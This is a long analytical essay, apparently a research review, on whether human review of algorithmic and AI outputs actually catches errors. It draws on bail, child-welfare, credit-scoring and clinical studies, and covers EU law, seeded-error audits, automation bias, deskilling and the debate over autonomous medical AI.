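In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of judges in one US city made less accurate bail decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of that group did no better than chance. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. An agency that looked only at the average could take overrides away from the few judges who used them well, or keep them for the many who used them badly.

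The results from Wisconsin and this city may differ because the software or the officials differed. Pretrial scores are generally not very accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six such tools whose AUROCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, well below the 0.90 of the Toronto kidney model in its first test. A weak score leaves more room for a judge to improve on it, if the judge knows something relevant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that there is little evidence on when overriding them helps.

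Overrides can also widen racial gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research by the economist Alex Albright on bail in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after the state introduced risk scores. Judges in counties with larger white populations followed the scores more closely. Judges also overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Because of these overrides, even a tool that treated both groups identically could have had unequal effects.

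The form of the advice also affects decisions. In a separate study, Albright compared cases in which judges did and didn't receive an algorithm's recommendation. A recommendation for leniency raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) notes that the underlying risk predictions stayed the same. Judges may have followed the recommendations because they expected less blame for a bad outcome if they did. A judge who agrees with advice for that reason isn't an independent check on it.

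### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

Many governments allow risky software on condition that a person oversees it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee the software. In his view, the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of a human check gives officials a "false sense of security" and lets agencies adopt faulty software without answering for the harm.

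Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a given decision, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The Allegheny findings are evidence against the strongest version of Green's first claim, since trained staff resisted many scores that were too low. But the findings don't justify policies that only require a person to be present. Allegheny's screeners had other sources of information and discretion over their decisions, and a policy could require human oversight without providing either. The staff's good decisions also didn't fix the software, and human review can protect individual families while the fault continues to affect others.

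Under Green's alternative, agencies would have to justify real use in advance, but the best evidence about oversight comes from that use. Dane County's approach addresses this problem. The county tested the assessment on a random half of cases while an outside team measured the results, so it could learn whether the tool helped before relying on it everywhere. An agency could first run the software without showing officials its output, to find technical faults like Allegheny's, then hold a limited trial to see which recommendations officials overrule.

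Green's test should also compare overseen tools with officials working without software. If Rittenhouse and colleagues are right, rejecting the Allegheny tool because its overseers were imperfect would have left more children in danger and more families facing needless investigations.

### When a signature counts as a human decision in the EU

Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns whether people can oversee a system, while Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, concerns whether a person took part in the decision at all. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that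 the article is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

The obvious way to avoid the rule is to have an employee approve each result. EU data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that a token gesture is not enough and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU went further and examined what happened before the employee became involved.

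The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, National Law Review reports. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling relied on the German court's factual finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice left it to the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

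A final human signature is therefore not a complete defence. The ruling doesn't say what percentage of agreement counts as too much reliance. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed 61% of automatic flags over two years, far short of almost all cases. Agreement alone can't show how carefully anyone reviewed a case, so a lender whose staff nearly always follow the score should record what else they considered and which refusals they reversed.

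In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice ruled that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. This gives people a way to challenge a wrong score even if the official who approved it missed the error. Neither ruling addresses the quality of human review, which can be poor even when officials make their own decisions, as with the judges whose overrides were no better than chance.

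### What these officials had that reviewers of AI text may lack

Allegheny's screeners could read the details of the call and look up the family in the county's records. When the software wrongly counted a family's past reports as zero, screeners could still find the correct history there. Dane County's officials had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family. Doctors can similarly check a consultation note against what they remember if they were in the room, but they can't check an AI summary of a stranger's chart without opening the chart.

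The Allegheny tool also showed screeners only a score, not the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying those facts might have exposed the fault, but could have discouraged staff from checking the original records. An AI-written summary carries the same risk because it gives the reviewer a ready-made account of the case. Many of the screeners had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so the study can't show whether people who used it from the start would do as well.

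Feedback on outcomes probably doesn't explain the screeners' success. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that, at least before the tool was introduced, screeners did not learn what happened to families after their decision. Bail officials may hear when someone they released commits another crime, but they can never find out whether someone they detained would have done so. This feedback could make them too harsh. Allegheny could tell its screeners what each investigation found and, for families they chose not to investigate, whether a child later went into foster care.

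## Designing the check and measuring the reviewers

A deployer can choose what its reviewers see, in what order, and how many cases they get, and these choices can give them some of the advantages that Allegheny's screeners had. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard that itself needs testing, including its timing and the ways it can fail.

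Such a test has to measure both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. Suppose a warning on the screen mostly makes a reviewer more suspicious of everything, raising the catch rate from 40% to 60% but also the false-alarm rate from 3% to 12%. By the break-even formula, the reviewer reduced errors before the warning whenever the AI was wrong more than 7% of the time, but now the AI has to be wrong almost 17% of the time before review helps.

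### Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer

People tend to stick close to the first answer they see, so it seems sensible to have doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and had to keep or revise their answers. In both groups, the software could also set out where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed.

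Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, and those who answered before seeing it scored 82%. The 3-point difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Answering first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631, but this difference could also be due to chance. It grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

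This is weak evidence against answering first, because being swayed by the AI usually helped. The AI scored 87% alone, while physicians scored 75% before they saw its analysis. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial didn't measure how often physicians catch them in either order. Even physicians who had answered first could be misled. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

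The AI was also open to influence, since it often repeated the physician's diagnoses in this trial. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should run the AI without showing it the physician's answer, even if the physician sees the AI's result later.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists assessed tissue images by themselves, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer. The AI generally improved their performance, but the study also found a 7% rate of automation bias, measured as correct first assessments that pathologists abandoned for wrong advice. Answering first doesn't prevent such mistakes, but a hospital that stores both answers can count how often the AI corrected a doctor and how often it misled one.

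### Warnings, confidence and sources

Another approach is to show physicians a warning or confidence signal alongside the AI's answer. The follow-up to the trial by Qazi and colleagues tested such nudges on 72 physicians with six written cases. A hospital considering them should look separately at cases with flawed advice and cases with error-free advice, because higher accuracy on the flawed cases is worth having only if physicians keep accepting good advice on the others. A confidence signal can also be high when the answer is wrong, which would discourage physicians from checking it.

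Showing reviewers reasons and sources may help less than hoped. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), a study of software that grades teaching videos, cites earlier research in which explanations did not reliably stop people from relying too much on AI. An explanation written by the model can make a wrong answer more convincing, whereas a link to the line in the chart cited for a statement lets the reviewer check whether the line supports it. Google's overseers corrected factual errors consistently when they had the patient's transcript, which suggests using the screen space for original records.

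Reviewers can also state how confident they are. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* describes a field experiment in which 290 people on a medical labelling platform looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. Some answered yes or no, and others gave a probability. The researchers used images with known answers to correct each person's tendency to guess too low or too high, then corrected the group averages in the same way. When a fifth of the known-answer images showed cancerous cells, groups of nine missed about 28% of them with yes-or-no votes and about 9% with corrected probabilities, which had a false alarm rate of about 3%. A hospital could use this method for yes-or-no decisions that several people review, but it is less suited to a single doctor editing a letter, where there is little to average.

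### Making responsibility explicit

Hospitals often remind doctors that they remain responsible for whatever they sign. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), tested whether such reminders improve decisions. They randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians in China to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, then saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise any diagnosis that differed from the model's.

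| Message about responsibility | Final diagnosis right |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developer share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| Prompts about responsibility appear when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Telling physicians they were fully responsible made almost no difference. Prompts at the moment of disagreement, which Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility, raised accuracy by 12.5 points (confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Sharing responsibility equally seemed to lower accuracy, although that could be chance, and it clearly worsened the match between physicians' confidence and their accuracy.

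Physicians who got the prompts agreed with the AI more often and changed more of their own answers than those who got no message. That raises accuracy when the advice is mostly good, but the same prompts might lower it when the advice is bad. Liu and Wu report neither a catch rate nor the time per case, so the trial can't show whether physicians checked the AI more carefully and judged its advice better, or became more willing to accept it.

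The prompts also could not correct errors that the physician and the AI shared, because the physician went straight to the next case whenever the two agreed. Lesser concerns are that the groups were small, the cases came from a licensing exam, and prompts that appear every day may lose their effect. Liu and Wu filed their plan before collecting data but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. The prompts are cheap enough for a hospital to try, provided it includes some wrong AI advice when testing them.

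### Limiting volume and choosing which cases people see

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time, but its *Human review* gives no figure for the caseload. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make pathologists give up correct answers more often, but it appeared to worsen the harm to their performance.

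A rough calculation can help set a limit. Suppose a doctor has one hour to check 60 drafts. At one minute each, the doctor skims them all and catches, say, 15% of the errors. At three minutes each, the doctor can check only 20 drafts but catches 60% of the errors in them. If those 20 are a random third, careful checking finds 20% of all errors, compared with 15% from skimming. If the clinic can pick out the riskiest 20, it will do better. The percentages are invented, so a clinic would have to measure its own at both speeds. It would also have to decide what to do with the other 40 drafts. Any that could do serious harm should wait or go to someone else.

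Software can choose which cases people review. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, trained a program to send each chest x-ray to the AI alone, to a person alone, or to a person who also saw the AI's advice. This approach outperformed the AI alone, unaided people, and people who always had the AI's advice. The test used stored readings, so it couldn't show how radiologists would behave if they knew they were seeing only some cases.

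A milder version shows every case to the clinician but hides the AI's advice when it is likely to mislead. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians making treatment decisions. Hiding doubtful predictions reduced the harm from bad advice overall, but clinicians missed more patients who had the condition. Clinicians may take a missing prediction as reassurance, so the screen should show that the AI has no reliable answer.

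Using software to select cases for review fails when the software doesn't detect its own errors. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, the simulation of food-benefit payments, reviewing only the cases that AI had flagged brought 17 jurisdictions to the target when the AI detected 60% of detectable errors. Perfect detection raised that number only to 21, because the software couldn't detect some kinds of error. Adding ordinary review, which also covered unflagged cases, raised the totals to 25 with 60% detection and 27 with perfect detection. A deployer that sends only some cases to a person should therefore also send a random sample of the rest.

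### Why people miss rare errors

A good AI system is hard to review because most of its output is correct. Researchers have studied this situation for two decades in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag or a tumour on a scan. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a well-known experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

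*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from everything else about as well, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. For example, someone who has seen 200 clean bags in a row is more likely to take an odd shape for an umbrella. The average shift was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations, though the true average may be lower because small studies tended to report bigger effects. Expertise made no reliable difference, so the analysis gives no reason to expect senior reviewers to be immune.

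Feedback after every case made this shift larger. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. A hospital that tells its reviewers each time they were right to approve a draft could therefore make them worse at catching errors.

Adding reviewers doesn't always help, because they all tend to miss rare problems. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* reanalyses an earlier experiment in which a tenth of the cells were cancerous. Individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote of seven missed even more. If each person is right 49% of the time, a majority vote of three is right only 48.5% of the time. Letting any one reviewer's objection stop the case avoids this problem. Two independent reviewers who each miss 51% would both miss only 26%, but their false alarms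 would also add up.

Finding a tumour and noticing a false sentence are different tasks, so these percentages can't predict how often a doctor will catch errors in drafts. The effect probably goes in the same direction for both tasks.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real outputs to measure whether reviewers catch it. Airport screening machines similarly add a fake gun or explosive to the image of a real bag, then immediately notify the screener that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain.

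Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students searched screens full of letters for a T or an O. In the experiment that tracked eye movements, 32 students found 68.0% of real targets in ordinary sessions and 75.6% in sessions with planted targets, with no significant change in false alarms. The researchers attribute the gain to students' belief that targets were more common, rather than to the feedback. This fits the finding by Caruso and colleagues, because feedback on planted targets alone makes targets seem more common, while feedback on every case makes them seem rare.

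However, in another of the experiments, students who saw planted Ts but no planted Os got no better at finding Os. A clinic that plants only wrong doses may train its doctors to look for wrong doses but leave them just as likely to overlook a missing allergy. The planted errors therefore have to cover each type that matters.

Other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports tests of seven remedies for missed targets, including slower responses and paired searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Seeded errors are therefore more dependable for measuring reviewers than for improving them.

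The table compares the designs with the clearest figures.

| Design | Caught more? | More false alarms? | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician answers before seeing the AI (Everett and colleagues) | Not measured | Not measured | 57 seconds more per case than seeing the AI first, possibly by chance |
| Responsibility prompts at disagreement (Liu and Wu) | Not measured, though accuracy rose | Not measured | Not reported |
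| Planted targets throughout the work (Becker and colleagues) | Yes | No clear change | 50 extra screens for every 150 real ones |
| Cancerous cells in half of the known-answer images instead of a fifth (*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*) | Yes | Yes | No extra images |

Only the planted targets in the third row clearly raised the catch rate without making people more suspicious in general, and that result came from students working with letters. For the labellers in the last row, fewer misses mostly came with more false alarms.

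Good seeded errors are hard to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in ten research papers. The first set was so basic that AI models found every error. Creating better ones required deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Deletions matter even more in medicine, where omissions are often the most common error in AI-written notes.

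A seeded error must never reach a patient. If a reviewer approves a reply containing one, the software should hold the reply, tell the reviewer what was wrong, and replace it with the proper draft.

### A worked example: grading teaching videos

The EduPanel study shows how to use planted errors to calculate a break-even point. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each. Dong and colleagues had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, leaving 26 usable planted errors. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had changed any of its scores.

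Counting a low agreement rating as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors. They also gave low ratings to 10% of the AI scores that were about right. The break-even AI error rate is therefore

0.10/(0.44 + 0.10) = 18.5%

Suppose the AI produced 1,000 scores and 100 were wrong. The experts would miss 56 of those and change 90 of the 900 correct scores to wrong ones, increasing the number of wrong scores from 100 to 146. If 300 were wrong, they would miss 168 and change 70 of the 700 correct scores to wrong ones, reducing the total from 300 to 238.

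Larger errors were easier to catch, so the break-even point depends on the size of the error. The last column assumes the same 10% false-alarm rate throughout.

| Size of planted error | Catch rate | Break-even AI error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 26% |
| 3 points | 41% | 20% |
| 4 points | 55% | 15% |

The formula works only if experts fix the errors they notice, but these experts revised only 21% of their own 312 ratings on the planted items, so at least half of the errors they noticed led to no revision. That may have been reasonable in this study, because the experts had already written their own scores and could reject a bad suggestion by ignoring it. But in a clinic where the AI's draft goes out unless someone changes it, a doctor who notices an error and does nothing lets it through. An audit should therefore count the errors left in the final output rather than how often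 reviewers had doubts.

The planted errors were probably a fairer test than real ones, since Dong and colleagues removed any that the experts couldn't have verified from the video. A real mistake in a biology video was harder to catch. The narrator placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted it, including one who admitted not knowing the subject. The AI correctly flagged the mistake.

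### What to measure in routine work

**Second readings.** Seeded errors test reviewers only on mistakes that someone thought to plant. To find other mistakes, a second expert has to reread real cases, including approved ones. Doctronic's second physicians never saw the approved cases. Mixing approved and overridden cases keeps the second reader from guessing the first reviewer's verdict.

**Time per case** can prove that a review didn't happen, as with Cigna's 1.2-second denials. A 100-word draft takes about 25 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so an approval after five seconds should be checked. A longer time doesn't prove that a review happened, because a reviewer who knows about the minimum time can leave the window open without reading. This is one reason not to reward or punish reviewers on time alone.

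The ICO expects organisations to log each override with the reason, and to be able to reopen decisions if a reviewer proves unreliable. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers are given deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. The log is much more useful if someone later compares each override with what happened to the patient, although, as with bail decisions, outcomes can't settle every case.

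Comparing a reviewer's final answers with the truth can still mislead if the reviewer's unaided answers aren't known. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. The AI displayed a wrong diagnosis in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so the wrong advice had replaced a right answer in only 12. Without the unaided diagnoses, the 93 matches would have looked like severe automation bias.

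Those 12 cases matter too. Pathologists working alone had been right in at most 39 of the 120 cases, so with the AI they got wrong at least three in ten of the cases they had got right alone. A hospital that knew only the figure of 93 might send its pathologists on a course about automation bias, when the larger problem was that pathologists and the AI tended to get the same samples wrong. Those samples need a different kind of reviewer or another test.

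### A sample monthly audit

The numbers in this example audit are invented. Ten doctors at a clinic check 4,000 AI-drafted replies in a month. They approve 3,800 and change the substance of 200. The clinic plants errors in 60 extra drafts and asks independent clinicians to reread 300 of the real ones.

| Check | Cases | Result | Trigger for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that could cause severe harm | 20 | 17 caught | Fewer than 18 caught: two people approve every reply about medicines until a repeat test goes well |
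| Other planted errors, half of them omissions | 40 | 19 caught | Fewer than half caught two months running: redesign the screen or cut the caseload |
| Second reading of approved drafts | 200 | 4 wrong | Any severe error: contact the patient and recheck 50 similar replies |
| Second reading of changed drafts | 100 | 60 fixed an error, 40 spoiled a correct draft | More than a third spoiled: go through examples with the doctors |
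| Approvals in under 10 seconds | 3,800 | 5% | Over 10% for any doctor: reread 30 of that doctor's quick approvals |
| Emergency visits within a week of a reply | 12 | 1 linked to a reply | Any link: investigate the draft and its approval |

This month's severe planted errors, spoiled drafts and emergency visit all require action. The second readings can also be used to estimate the catch rate on real errors. Four wrong replies in 200 suggest about 76 among the 3,800 approved. Of the 200 changed drafts, about 120 had an error that the doctors fixed, and 80 were correct until the doctors spoiled them. The AI was therefore wrong in about 196 drafts, or 4.9%. The doctors caught 61% of those errors and spoiled 2.1% of the correct drafts, which puts their break-even point at 3.3%. Their review reduced wrong replies from about 196 to about 156.

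That estimate is imprecise because it depends on only four wrong replies. The 95% confidence interval for four in 200 runs from about 0.5% to 5%, so the true catch rate could be from 38% to 85%. Three months of similar results would narrow the range to 48–75%. The doctors also caught 36 of the 60 planted errors, or 60%, which is close to the estimate from real cases. If the two figures were far apart, the planted errors would probably be easier or harder to catch than the real ones.

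The audit takes about 16 hours, at three minutes for each second reading and one minute for each planted draft. The doctors' checking takes about 67 hours at a minute per draft, so the audit adds roughly a quarter to the time spent on review. Each doctor sees only six planted errors a month, which is too few to tell a careless reviewer from an unlucky one. The clinic should therefore wait for about six months of results before comparing individuals.

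## Deciding when to relax sign-off and who answers for missed errors

The clinic in the sample audit has good reason to keep its review, because its AI is wrong in 4.9% of drafts, above its doctors' break-even point of 3.3%. A better model might be wrong in only 1%. If the doctors' catch rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same, their review would then raise wrong replies from 40 a month to about 99. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and the two Khoslas argue in a *JAMA* essay that much of medicine will soon be in this position. The physician Vinay Prasad, who thinks their central claim could well be true, describes a fierce response from other doctors.

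### What each side wants

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel and colleagues limit their argument to five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at all five and that the gap will widen.

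Medical Economics reports that the essay partly attributes the harm from doctors' corrections to algorithm aversion, a tendency to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. This aversion appeared in roughly 75% of studies and was strongest among highly trained experts. It raises the false-alarm rate, so a hospital that trains its doctors to resist automation bias may replace one problem with the other.

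The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, wants physicians to keep final authority. "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop," its chief executive, John Whyte, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). In November the AMA adopted a policy that rules out licensing AI as a physician. But the AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) says the aim is not to preserve every task doctors now perform. The AMA expects physicians to help define "where human oversight remains essential", which implies that oversight may not be essential everywhere.

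Most doctors seem to agree with the AMA. In a survey by Sermo, a physician network, 99% wanted physicians to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none wanted AI to manage routine decisions unsupervised, according to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. The article doesn't give the sample size. The survey is also weak evidence about safety, since most of the doctors who missed planted errors in patient messages had called the drafts trustworthy.

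The essay is mainly about accuracy, while the AMA is also concerned with accountability and patients' trust. An AI could make half as many mistakes as doctors and still leave an injured patient with nobody to hold responsible. Some patients may also want a person to make certain decisions, such as when to stop treatment, even if software would choose better by some measure.

Accountability and consent are good reasons to have someone responsible and to let patients ask for a doctor, but much weaker reasons to have a doctor approve every output. A hospital can accept legal responsibility for letters that no doctor has read, and it can tell patients in advance that software will decide. If review causes more harm than it prevents, requiring a doctor's signature leaves patients worse off.

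### Testing the accuracy claim in live care

Most of the essay's evidence comes from simulated cases, and *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) concludes that such comparisons do not establish safety or effectiveness in real patient care. In one comparison, expert physicians judged how well Google's AMIE and human doctors drew out the complaints of actors playing patients. The experts rated AMIE favourably in 97% of cases and the doctors in 50%. The doctors had to type their questions, which is not how they usually take a history.

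In another study, a Microsoft system and human doctors tried to diagnose 56 difficult cases. The system was right about four times as often, but the doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The study is a fair test of what doctors know, but weaker evidence of what a hospital would lose by removing them, because they can normally look things up or ask a specialist.

Whyte raised a similar objection, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Wired. He pointed out that some of the essay's sources were only simulations and that some contradicted its conclusions. Emanuel replied that the essay predicts the situation in four years, when AI should be much better. That is a reasonable defence of a forecast, but a hospital deciding now whether to relax sign-off needs evidence about its current system.

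In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) at Oxford tested whether chatbots help people who have to describe the case themselves. They gave 1,298 people invented medical scenarios and asked them what to do. Language models working directly from the scenarios identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who didn't use them.

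Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on medical AI, used the Oxford study to argue that doctors are still needed to work out which facts matter. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who object that the participants were describing someone else's symptoms. One participant turned "the worst headache" of a patient's life into a "bad headache", which a person in that much pain would be unlikely to do. This is a good reason not to rely on the study's exact figures, but it doesn't show that sick people report everything important. The models in the study are also now old.

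People who favor relaxing sign-off get their best evidence from 461 real online visits. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer et al., 2025) had physicians grade the advice of an AI that had questioned each patient, along with the treating doctor's final advice. The graders rated the AI's advice optimal in 77% of visits and the doctors' in 67%. They rated the AI's advice potentially harmful in 2.8% of visits and the doctors' in 4.6%.

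Emanuel and Baker-Butler say this disproves the idea that AI outperforms doctors only on tidy written cases. It weakens that idea considerably, but the study can't show that doctors made the AI's advice worse, because nobody knows whether they looked at it. The graders also knew which advice came from the AI. The visits covered a limited range of common complaints, such as coughs and urinary symptoms. K Health, which makes the AI, funded the research.

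A randomised trial of insulin dosing is stronger evidence, although it had only 32 patients. Patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. This was probably partly because the AI could adjust a dose between appointments, which benefits patients but doesn't require the AI to have better judgement than a doctor.

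Sumant Ranji argues in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that decades of quality improvement in medicine are a reason for caution. Health services judge quality by structures, processes and patients' outcomes. Most of the essay's evidence concerns processes, such as whether a treatment follows guidelines, but better processes don't always make patients healthier.

The live evidence therefore supports trials of AI working alone on a few well-defined tasks, but not yet removing doctors from all five tasks in the essay. Emanuel and Baker-Butler compare supervised medical AI to human drivers in cars with automatic safety features, who they say kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. Their case would be much stronger if medical AI had a comparable record with real patients.

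### Varying oversight by task

Between these positions, some doctors want AI's independence to vary with the task and how well it performs. In *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, Mesko (2026) sets four conditions for unsupervised prescribing. The AI needs a defined scope, evidence from studies of real patients, an ability to recognise cases it should refer, and clear legal liability. Mesko expects prescription renewals and low-risk skin treatments to come first, with broad prescribing perhaps a decade away.

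The AMA has also moved in this direction. Its October framework for AI agents says that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Bruce (2026) in Becker's Hospital Review. This is hard to reconcile with a permanent rule that a physician must approve everything, because it implies that some level of evidence would be enough to earn that authority.

Referral is the weakest of Mesko's conditions, because an AI may fail to detect when a case is beyond its ability. Software can easily refer every patient who reports a new symptom, but it will miss failing kidneys if nobody has asked about them and it can't see the lab results. Mesko's approach therefore works best where a short list of facts determines whether a case is safe and the software can check all of them.

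### Whether reviewers keep the skill to review

Doctors who rely on AI may gradually lose the ability to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations from the three months before and after four Polish centres introduced AI, at the end of 2021, to highlight possible growths.

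| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without using it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, using it | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a loss of skill within three months would be alarming.

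But the study was observational, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or seen different patients. The detection rate with AI was also lower than the earlier rate without it. Either AI made up for only part of the lost skill, or adenomas had become rarer or harder to find for some other reason. The study didn't include centres that hadn't introduced AI for comparison, and it didn't measure missed cancers.

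A better study would introduce AI at different hospitals on randomly chosen dates and keep testing doctors without it for at least a year. Until several hospitals have repeated the result, the six-point fall is a reason to monitor doctors' skills but a poor estimate of how much skill other doctors will lose.

Research on pilots suggests some skills fade faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. Their instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. If the same is true of doctors, a reviewer might still read a chart fluently but be slower to notice that the diagnosis is wrong.

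Emanuel and colleagues cite skill loss as a reason to leave the doctor out. The AMA draws the opposite conclusion and wants training to preserve the independent expertise that oversight requires. A hospital can find out which conclusion applies to its own staff by having clinicians handle a random share of suitable cases without AI and tracking their results. It needs to do this even if it plans to end sign-off, because it can't restore sign-off later if nobody can do the checking.

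### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failures, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but they had spent most of their careers supervising automation, which left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. Much of the public blame went to the pilots.

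Toro-Tobon (2026) makes a similar argument about medicine in *Clinician in the loop*, that human oversight is moving responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. A doctor who has one minute to approve a draft and no access to the patient's record is in the position Elish describes. But the lawyers who filed invented cases could have looked them up, so holding them responsible was fair. Before blaming a reviewer, an investigator should ask whether the reviewer had the time, information and authority to stop the error.

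A hospital may want a doctor to sign off on every output even when its reviewers add more errors than they remove, because the doctor then shares the blame for mistakes.

### What mock jurors punish

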